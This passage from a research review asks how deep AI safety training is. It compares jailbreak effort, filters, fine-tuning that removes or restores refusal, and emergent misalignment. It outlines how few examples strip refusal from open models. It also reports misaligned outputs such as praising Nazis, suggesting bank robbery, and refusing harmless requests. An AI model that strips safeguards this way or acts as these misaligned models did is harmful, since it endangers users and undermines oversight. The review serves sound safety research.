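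The theorem's assumptions are also stronger than they sound in the usual summary, which is that a prompt can draw out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, but the proof needs a whole component that stays bad whatever the prompt and stays distinguishable sentence after sentence. Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real network, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of $P_-$. Training a model to recover from bad starts makes the assumption that the component stays bad less likely to hold. The theorem does not show whether the prompt fits into the model's context window, how hard it is to find without a badly behaved copy, or whether a filter would block it.

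### Unequal searches

A jailbreak is usually the best of many prompts tried, whereas a prompt meant to make a model more cautious is often a first draft. This difference in search effort alone can create an asymmetry. Suppose prompts shift the log-odds of refusal by normally distributed amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the most harmful of 10,000 prompts will lower the log-odds by about 3.9, while the most cautious of five will raise them by about 1.2. A model that starts at log-odds of 3, or 95% refusal, would fall to about 30% under the first prompt and rise to about 98% under the second. Using log-odds corrects for saturation but not for unequal search effort, because the prompts really do differ in strength.

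Effort changes the results in practice too. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. With multiple turns, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% against Claude Opus 4.5, but all three of Amazon's Nova models became harder to attack. The ranking of models can therefore depend on how an attacker uses the effort.

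Prompts that nobody chose for their effect on safety offer a fairer comparison. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then reused them after giving the models ordinary system prompts describing five personality types. In one case, a personality prompt raised the jailbreak success rate from 2% to 58%, and in another, a prompt lowered it from 54% to 2%. The shifts in log-odds are 4.2 and 4.1, so at the extremes, these prompts protected models about as strongly as they exposed them.

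These two cases come from different models and attacks, and they stand out among 105 combinations of model, attack and personality. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack (86%), but if each of the five prompts were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, at least one would raise it in 97% of pairs. No personality had a consistent effect. For example, conscientiousness added 56 percentage points under one attack on Llama-2-7B and none under another.

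Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online, in a setting where the attack normally succeeded 14% of the time. The prompts changed that rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points, or −1.4 to +2.4 in log-odds. Here the largest harmful shift exceeded the largest protective one, though the protective shift left a success rate of only 4%, which is hard to measure precisely. None of the personality prompts produced any harmful compliance without a jailbreak, so they changed how well the models withstood an attack but did not remove refusal by themselves.

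Some researchers optimise system prompts for safety, and Park and colleagues mention a method that learns them from harmful and safe examples. To compare directions, an experiment would have to run two such searches on one model, one towards safety and one towards harm, with the same number of trials and the same prompt length limit. Jagadeesh and colleagues came closer to this than most by giving one model both helpful and harmful character prompts, but they did not search for the most effective prompt of each kind.

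### Over-refusal as the opposite direction

The two searches also need requests on which refusal can change in the direction being tested. Models usually refuse nearly all harmful requests already, so a prompt that encourages caution has more room to show its effect on harmless ones. Over-refusal tests are therefore the natural counterpart of jailbreak tests, because refusal of harmless requests starts low and can rise.

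*Making Your LLMs More Objective* measures both on the same three models, using system prompts that assign roles and personalities. Without mitigation, Llama-3.2-3B refused 71% of harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones. On average, a trait prompt changed these rates by 6.4 and 6.9 percentage points. It reversed the model's decision on 12.4% of harmful requests and 11.4% of harmless ones.

By these measures, refusal is about equally unstable for harmful and harmless requests. A rough conversion to log-odds gives average changes of 0.3 for harmful requests and 0.6 for harmless ones, which suggests refusal of harmless requests was, if anything, easier to move. But both measures ignore direction, so they count a prompt that makes the model safer the same as one that makes it more dangerous. A test of asymmetry would have to report increases and decreases in refusal separately.

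Measuring refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests also shows what kind of change a prompt produced. If both rates rise by the same log-odds, the prompt has made the model more reluctant overall but no better at telling the requests apart. At 71% and 14%, the gap is 2.7 in log-odds. An attack that makes the model answer harmful requests without changing how it treats harmless ones narrows this gap. An instruction to agree to everything may lower both rates and leave the gap unchanged, but jailbreak success alone can't distinguish this effect from that of the attack.

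Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that uses the same pairing, with harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The index combines refusal of the harmful requests with compliance on the harmless ones and gives refusal more weight. That makes sense for someone choosing a model, but a combined score can't show which direction was easier. The index also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so it compares protected services with models alone.

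### The model and the filters around it

The most cited figures on expert effort have the same complication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, they broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

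The institute attributes this roughly fortyfold difference in attack effort to several added layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses, so it does not show that the disposition became forty times deeper. Some monitors cover only one category of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, against 10 minutes for other harmful content. Filters aimed at biology would likely produce a gap this large, although more safety training on biology could also do so.

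Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off any separate monitor and easily remove refusal from the weights, so this ratio again reflects several differences. Greater general ability does not seem to protect models. The institute found that scores on a demanding science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

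Newer studies measure effort in dollars or attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, reports the chance that safeguards break within one attempt. For chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance against the first and about 50 against the second. Hours, dollars and attempts can't be converted into one another, and all three measure the effort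 needed to break safeguards rather than the effort needed to make a model more cautious.

Filters can also produce over-refusal. In *RefusalBench*'s May 2026 results, 19 leading models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts about biological research. The provider strongly predicted refusal, and Anthropic's service was especially likely to refuse. But 99.8% of that service's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, and *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to how users reach the model, not to the model's weights.

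This confound biases results toward refusal, because an output filter can replace an answer with a refusal but not the reverse. Testing through a filtered service therefore makes refusal look harder to remove, and over-refusal easier to induce, than they are in the model alone. A researcher could mistake the filter's effect for caution that training installed deeply.

Testing with the filters off avoids this. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute disabled the cyber classifiers to measure what the model itself would attempt. Comparing jailbreaks and over-refusal requires the same access, so that each prompt can be run once with the filters on and once with them off. The difference between the two runs would measure the filters' contribution, and only the unfiltered run would be evidence about the trained disposition.

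## Fine-tuning safety away and training it back

Steering and prompts reveal little about how much training it takes to undo a disposition. Fine-tuning tests this directly. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can remove refusal from a chat model and that a little more can restore it, but they disagree about why.

### The theory of elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour under further training. They call a deliberate return inverse alignment. Suppose developers align a starting model on a dataset $D_a$. Inverse alignment succeeds if someone can bring the aligned model back to within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the starting model using a much smaller dataset $D_b$. Asymmetry is therefore part of the definition, because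 undoing the alignment must take much less data than creating it.

The theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that assigns a text probability $p$ can store it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. When a model learns from several datasets, its predictions become an average over them, weighted by size. Alignment data make up a tiny share, so they have little weight.

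Now add a small amount of new, unrelated data. If $\gamma$ measures how badly the model fits a dataset, the theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right)$$

where $k$ is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and $l$ is the size of the new data divided by the size of the alignment data. The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant". In words, the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. With $k = 1{,}000$, new data that raised the cost of storing pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token would raise the cost of alignment text by about 1 bit.

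The unstated constant matters, though, because it divides $k$ by roughly $\alpha^2$ in the proof, which assumes that $\alpha$ is large. $\alpha$ is larger when the probabilities of different texts are more equal. If $\alpha$ is 10, the thousandfold difference shrinks to about tenfold.

The proof also relies on these assumptions:

- The model learns all the datasets together, as one mixture.
- It fits that mixture as well as its size allows, and larger models capture longer stretches of text.
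- The datasets are independent of one another, and the probabilities in each follow the same Pareto distribution, a curve with a few very common items and many rare ones.
- Every token is a 0 or a 1.
- The new data are few compared with the alignment data, which are few compared with the pretraining data.

The assumption of a single mixture is the most troublesome. Developers pretrain a model and then align it, and any further fine-tuning comes after that. Recent training usually affects a network more than older training, but the theory doesn't account for order.

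The direction of the change is also less certain than its size. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compression rate. A lower compression rate is better, so a higher $\gamma$ should mean a better fit, but they interpret it as a worse one. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the fits to the pretraining data and the alignment data both improve. This is possible for the alignment data, because unrelated text dilutes a mixture dominated by pretraining data and can bring that mixture slightly closer to the alignment data. On the intended reading, both fits get worse, which isn't a return to pretraining either. The theorem gives a reason to expect a small dataset's influence to be fragile, but only experiments can show which way a model moves.

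### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, its rapid return to that behaviour after alignment.

One experiment tested resistance by fine-tuning three base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on data for general instructions, truthfulness and safety, and saving a snapshot after each third of the data. Later snapshots were then trained on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on answers written by later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. On the safety data, the loss was 0.3% to 17% lower.

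A lower loss does not mean that going backwards is easier. When a model $p$ trains on text from a source $q$, its expected loss is

$$L = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is how unpredictable the source's text is, and training cannot remove it. Only the divergence measures what the model still has to learn. If the early snapshot's answers had an entropy of 0.15 and the late snapshot's 0.20, losses of 0.17 and 0.22 would both leave a divergence of 0.02, so the model would have the same amount left to learn in each case. Subtracting the entropy, or counting the training steps until the answers match, would be a better test. All the snapshots had also been through some fine-tuning already, so none of these runs tried to recover the base model itself.

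In the rebound experiments, which changed behaviour more, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe answers in another), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline eventually levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to resistance near the pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

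Rebound is the main obstacle to inferring depth from ease of removal. If models with more safety training lose it faster, then a fast loss could be a sign of extensive training. Rebound is also a problem for the theorem, because ten times as much alignment data makes $k$ ten times smaller, which should make alignment less fragile relative to pretraining. Ji and colleagues instead explain rebound by distance, comparing the model to a spring that pulls harder the further it is stretched.

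Part of rebound can happen without any spring-like pull towards the model's earlier state. In the logistic example earlier, each contrary example moves the model in proportion to how strongly the model shows the trait, so a model that starts at 95% falls faster at first than one that starts at 73%. But it can't fall below the other model, because when it reaches 73% it is only where the other started, and the other has already moved further down. Since Ji and colleagues found that the more heavily trained models did end up worse, something else must have changed. One possibility, which Wolf and colleagues raised for prompts, is that training that separates good from bad behaviour more cleanly also makes it easier to swap one for the other.

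Ji and colleagues also found rebound when they trained Qwen models on negative film reviews and then on positive ones, so rebound is not limited to training against safety. Both results could reflect a return to a fairly neutral pretrained model, but they would also fit the simpler rule that one-sided training is quick to reverse, whichever side came first.

### Safety lost to harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO), after which no harmful test request succeeded. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate was 66.96% after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000. Nearly all the loss came in the first 2% of the data, so testing only after 5,000 examples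 would have greatly overstated how much fine-tuning refusal could withstand.

They also used supervised fine-tuning to vary the amount of safety training. The table gives attack success rates after training on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca or Dolly instruction dataset. Before this training, the rates were 6% to 7% for the ordinary chat models and 0% for those with extra safety training.

| Model and harmless data | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | About 10,000 safety examples |
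|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In every row, the models with 10,000 safety examples lost less than those with 256. This is the opposite of rebound, though the later fine-tuning used harmless data, not unsafe answers. But the models with 256 examples always did worse than models with no extra safety training. If persistence measured the amount of safety training, it would rise steadily across each row, but it never does. Some gaps are small, and the results average only two runs, but the drop at 256 examples appears with both models and both datasets.

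The method of fine-tuning mattered more than the amount of safety training. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Llama chat model on 100 Alpaca examples, the figure was 75.4% if they updated all its weights and 2.4% if they used LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%. So the number of examples is a poor measure of how strong the fine-tuning is, and a researcher could call the same refusals fragile or sturdy depending on which method they tried.

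General damage to the model accounts for some of the loss of safety. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples cut the ordinary Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, barely above guessing. Domingues and colleagues would flag a fall of more than five points as possible damage. But Qwen's score fell by only 4.6 points after 100 examples, while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, so damage is unlikely to be the main cause.

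Refusal also came back readily. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. Without any retraining, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples. Refusal took far fewer examples to restore than to remove, but the counts aren't directly comparable because only the safety examples targeted refusal. Guo and colleagues also checked the restored models only on general benchmarks, so the models may have been refusing harmless requests too. In two of the eight restored models they report, accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test fell by more than 10 points.

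Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm in place but disrupts the route from recognition to refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but a signal for compliance overtook it. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. This is weak evidence for a special route, since copying so late in the network transfers most of the output anyway. The effect of a simple apology is more persuasive, because an apology adds no knowledge about harm. The model must therefore have kept most of what it needed to refuse.

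### Does the model return to pretraining?

A model that loses refusal hasn't necessarily moved back toward its pretrained state. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They measured the size of the gradient for each of 15,000 harmless examples, which indicates how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two chat models on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients, or 3,000 chosen at random.

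Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples with large gradients left it at a divergence of 0.51 from the pretrained model and 0.14 from the original chat model. With moderate gradients, the divergences were 0.68 and 0.06. Attack success rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with large gradients but only to 4.9% with moderate ones. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. In both models, the training that harmed safety most also left the model closest to its pretrained state, as elasticity predicts.

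Larger gradients also move a model further from its aligned state, however, which gives it more opportunity to approach the pretrained one. Bach and colleagues therefore took the weights that alignment had changed most and compared the direction of the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In the last layer of Qwen, the cosine similarity in one component was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for mid-sized ones. In Llama the figures were 0.104 and 0.102, and middle layers showed no difference in either model. If a pull toward the pretrained weights exists, it explains only a small part of the direction of these updates.

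The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification. A chat model tends to answer at length, so fitting these examples required an abrupt change of style. That change could have caused much of the damage attributed to elasticity.

### Opposite pushes on the same models

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal only by accident. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately misaligned four open chat models with six training methods, using 390 unsafe questions with harmful answers. They then tried to realign two of the models with the same six methods. Three judge models voted on whether each answer to 1,900 test questions was unsafe.

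The table shows the share of unsafe answers after misalignment by three of the methods, with the shift in log-odds in brackets. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model both to imitate the preferred answer and to prefer it over a rejected one. DPO trains only the preference, and LoRA here refers to plain imitation.

| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.74 (+1.6) | 0.41 (+0.3) | 0.76 (+1.8) |
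| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.78 (+1.1) | 0.60 (+0.3) | 0.77 (+1.1) |
| GLM-4 | 0.25 | 0.75 (+2.2) | 0.43 (+0.8) | 0.69 (+1.9) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 (+1.5) | 0.23 (+2.6) | 0.80 (+5.2) |

Zhang and colleagues describe Gemma 2 as the most resistant model, and by raw scores it was, except under ORPO. On the log-odds scale, much of that resistance comes from its starting score. LoRA moved Gemma about as far as Llama and further than Mistral, and both DPO and ORPO moved Gemma the furthest. Gemma did resist AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, which shifted it by only 0.1 but shifted Llama by 1.8. The difficulty of removing Gemma's refusals therefore depended on the method, so these results give no single answer to how deep the refusals were.

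ORPO was the best method for misalignment on average. For realignment, DPO usually worked best, though it did less well on models that LoRA had misaligned, and it reduced Llama's general ability. This change of best method does not by itself show that safety and harm sit differently in the network, because the data and starting models also differed. The harmful data paired explicit answers with stock refusals, a clear and repetitive contrast, whereas the 950 realignment examples came from another source and paired two answers, one merely less harmful than the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change of best method partly to this difference in data. Misalignment also began with the developers' chat models, while realignment began with models that the experimenters had just altered.

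Realignment sometimes even reduced safety. Most of the methods had failed to misalign Gemma, and when Zhang and colleagues applied safety training to these still mostly safe copies, three of the six methods made them less safe. Safety training can evidently do this when its examples are weaker than the model's existing behaviour.

The closest thing to a matched comparison is a test that used the same 390 questions to misalign and realign Llama 3.1, swapping the preferred and rejected answers to change direction. It ran for five rounds with ORPO. The swapped data realigned the model better than either outside dataset, but the process was not reversible. Each round of misalignment produced a slightly less unsafe model than the last, and each round of realignment a slightly less safe one, until both levelled off. General ability declined modestly. Elasticity would predict a drift toward pretrained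 behaviour, and deep safety training would predict a drift toward refusal, but misalignment and realignment both weakened. Each round merged a new correction into the weights, so later rounds may have been working against the accumulated earlier edits.

When training is targeted, removing and restoring safety seem to take similar numbers of examples as well. Thirteen unsafe examples were enough for LoRA to badly compromise Llama 3.1, and Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to restore the same model after harmless fine-tuning. The two experiments used different methods and tests, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, the results don't support the idea that instilling safety takes far more examples than removing it, at least in a model that has already learned to refuse.

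### How a harmless path can bend

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on an unrelated task such as mathematics can affect refusal because the weight updates curve toward the directions that refusal depends on. In this account, the updates miss those directions at first, as expected if refusal depends on only a few directions among billions of weights.

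Their account has three conditions. Safety must depend on a small set of directions in which the model's behaviour changes sharply. Fine-tuning must start out nearly at right angles to that set. And the slope of the fine-tuning loss must change along the way so as to steer the weights into it. If $\gamma$ now stands for the strength of that steering and $t$ for training time, the weights move into the sensitive directions by about $\tfrac12\gamma t^2$, just as an object under constant acceleration covers a distance that grows with the square of time. The damage grows with the square of this movement. With $\lambda$ for the sharpness of the sensitive directions,

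$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12\gamma t^2\right)^2=\tfrac18\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. A safety check early in fine-tuning could find almost nothing wrong shortly before a collapse.

The law is a lower bound for the start of training and assumes smooth, continuous updates and a model that begins in perfect agreement with its safety objective. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity concentrates in few directions, but they did not measure $\gamma$, which requires too much computation, or test the predicted fourth-power dependence on time. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions. This overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

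They call the loss of alignment inevitable under their conditions, but their results show that the conditions don't always hold. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised a small Qwen model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised a small Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the Llama model stayed at 1.10, but the Qwen model reached 3.63, so the protection that Guo and colleagues found is not general either.

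The geometric account explains fragility better than it explains asymmetry. It measures damage by divergence from the aligned model's behaviour, which is the same for small movements in opposite directions, so refusing a little more would count as just as much damage as refusing a little less. If harmless fine-tuning nearly always lowers refusal, something else about the data or the model must explain why. One possible explanation is pretraining, as the elasticity account proposes. Another is the harmless data, since nearly every example shows an assistant doing what the user asked.

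### Refusal that returns around an edit

Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring refusal back. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built ablation of the refusal direction into the weights of five chat models, and the mean refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset, and the mean rate rose to 61%. In Qwen3-14B, it rose from 12% to 86%.

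On average, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed along the refusal direction, and never more than 0.8%. The models evidently learned or recovered another way to refuse. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether training had reversed the removal of refusal, depending on whether they examined only the weights or only behaviour. Any measure of how hard a trait is to reverse has to specify which of these it uses.

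A simple pull toward pretraining doesn't easily explain this recovery, because base models have no particular disposition to refuse. But Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals, which may have been enough to restore the behaviour. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on another dataset, with harmful prompts but no written refusals to imitate, left the refusal rate at 7%. The datasets and settings also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of the training method.

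To test inducing a trait rather than removing one, Glass and colleagues strengthened a direction for brevity, which is not a safety trait. This cut the average reply from 108 to 61 tokens. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the average was 69 tokens, so this edit lasted better than the removal did. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which included refusals but few examples that specifically encouraged long answers. Results differed between models, though, with three keeping their brevity completely and two losing most or all of it.

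### Shallow training or competing objectives?

The case that safety training is shallow rests on how little further training it takes to undo it. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples removed most of the refusals that developers and experimenters had trained into Llama 3.1, while other skills survived better. In Guo and colleagues' control, the score of a Llama model trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a shift of 1.1 in log-odds, while the ordinary chat model's refusals shifted by 3.8. The refusals also returned with ten examples or an apology. These results are what one would expect if safety training had added a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge and habits that it left unchanged. Training can also make a behaviour harder to remove. Developers have built tamper-resistant safeguards for this purpose, and the beneficial-trait training of Jagadeesh and colleagues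 appears to have had a similar effect. It is therefore reasonable to say that other training left dispositions easier to remove.

The science control, however, isn't a fair comparison. Training on instruction data conflicts with refusal, because it rewards the model for answering every time, but it doesn't conflict with science. The safety training and the later fine-tuning both affect whether the model answers or declines, and the more recent training has the advantage. On this view, easy removal is evidence of how strongly the new training conflicts with the old, but almost no evidence of how well the old training took hold.

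Guo and colleagues tested one version of this idea by choosing harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, this lowered attack success from 83.0% to 54.2%. So conflict matters, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded without the most conflicting examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave a similar result in that model but did worse than random selection in another.

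In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on the same tasks with six training objectives. With small amounts of training, vulnerability to jailbreaks was similar for all six. With at least eight times as much, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO became the most vulnerable to one well-known jailbreak, and those trained with ORPO the least. This would favour the interference view, since the models' original safety training was the same in every case. But the pattern fades when the results are averaged over all jailbreaks and training budgets. On three of the four tasks, average vulnerability is between 10.8% and 12.4% for every objective, with overlapping margins of error. On the fourth, supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest average. Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave ORPO and DPO contrasts between safe and unsafe answers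 that supervised fine-tuning lacked.

Neither argument is decisive, partly because they answer different questions. "Refusal is shallow" is true of these open models in the sense that full fine-tuning easily removes refusal, and that should matter to anyone who releases a model's weights, whatever the cause. But it goes beyond the evidence to conclude that the safety training wasn't thorough, because how easily refusal can be removed depends on both the original training and the training used to undo it. When Guo and colleagues switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, attack success changed by a factor of 30, even though the model's safety training was the same. Emergent misalignment raises the same problem more sharply.

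A better control would be a harmless habit that conflicts with instruction data as much as refusal does. Researchers could train a model to decline gardening questions, using as many examples as they use for safety training, until it declines them as often as it refuses harmful requests. They could then fine-tune it on the same ordinary instructions. If both habits vanished equally fast, the speed would reflect the conflict between declining and answering. If the gardening refusals lasted longer, that would strengthen the case that something particular to safety training had left the safety refusals shallow.

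## Training a harmful trait in and out again

Researchers can also reverse the usual experiment by training a harmful trait into a model and then training it out. If ease of removal measures depth, a trait that disappears after a few good examples must have been shallow, which would be reassuring.

### Broad harm from narrow data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Two control datasets did not produce the effect on the standard questions. One paired the same requests with secure code, and in the other, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose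 such as teaching.

OpenAI researchers found the same effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measures misalignment with 44 questions, as the share of answers that a grader model rates as malicious or as promoting illegal or unethical acts.

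The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary model, so safety training seems to have offered little protection. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. Whether safety training looks shallow here therefore depends on the method used to install the harmful trait.

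### Comparing the two doses

To reverse the misalignment, the OpenAI researchers took the model trained on 6,000 insecure-code examples and fine-tuned it on good answers in batches of four. Secure code brought misalignment to almost zero within 30 to 35 steps, or 120 to 140 examples. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in 35 steps.

Removal with health advice used about 43 times fewer examples than installation. But at the paper's default batch size of 64 for installing misalignment, 6,000 examples take only 94 steps, so removal took 2.7 times fewer steps. Neither ratio compares the least training that would work in each direction, because 6,000 was just the number of examples the researchers used for installation.

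Much less data can sometimes install a harmful persona. Dubiński and colleagues describe a GPT-4.1 model trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one naming a favourite composer, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same formatting as those 90, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training used each of the 90 answers seven times, for a total of 630 examples counting repeats. This took fewer distinct examples than OpenAI's repair, but the trait was different and appeared only with that formatting.

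The starting points differ too. OpenAI had aligned GPT-4o extensively before anyone misaligned it, so the repair brought back an old disposition, while the bad data introduced a new one. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a reason to expect the return to be faster. They divide the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's present state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

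$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+\sum_i (p_i^+)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i (p_i^-)^2$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer, and $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities of token $i$ within each kind of answer. Each sum is larger when a few tokens have most of the probability. A mostly aligned model therefore tends to lose alignment under further training and a mostly misaligned one tends to regain it, and narrow training data strengthen both tendencies. Swapping the labels only flips the sign, so the formula is symmetric between the two directions. The theory covers small updates and assumes that one example's influence on another stays fairly stable during training.

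It also predicts that a previously aligned model will re-align faster than it first aligned, even if later training has hidden most of the earlier effect. Huang and colleagues report this speed-up in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. OpenAI's 140 examples may therefore reflect both how much alignment training GPT-4o had already received and how shallow the misalignment was.

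The required dose may also depend on what the bad training changed. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests two kinds of repair that don't use good advice. Training models to recognise their own writing reduced misalignment from all three bad datasets, each of which had weakened that skill. Training a second skill reduced misalignment from the two datasets that had weakened it, but not from bad medical advice, which had improved the skill. Three datasets are too few to be sure, but they suggest that whether a given repair works can depend on how the trait was induced.

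### How response length created an asymmetry

A better comparison would install and remove the trait repeatedly in one model, using the same questions each time. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question in a dataset of risky financial advice, producing 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers. They then trained the model on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and in a second sequence on safe, then risky, then safe ones. At regular intervals they sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended questions.

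In the first results, alignment appeared easy to restore and, once restored, very hard to remove. Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, but about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They produced new versions of the safe answers, each with about as many tokens as its risky counterpart, and repeated the training. This time, the re-aligned model became misaligned again when they trained it on risky advice again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

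The original experiment had compared long, safe answers with short, risky ones, so it could not separate the effect of safety from the effect of length. Supervised fine-tuning learns from every token of an answer, so if the safe answers were three times as long, 40 of them would contain as much text as 120 risky ones. Using the same number of safe and risky examples would then give unequal amounts of training text. Length could also affect the second round of risky training. A model that had just learned to write long answers would have to learn to write short ones as well as to give bad advice, and much of the training might go toward the change in style.

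Rao and colleagues conclude that the rapid re-alignment was largely an artefact of length. Their results more clearly support the narrower claim that its apparent *permanence* was an artefact. They don't state how many more examples re-alignment needed after matching. They also didn't try the reverse control of making the risky answers longer. If length caused the asymmetry, this should make misalignment quick to install and hard to remove.

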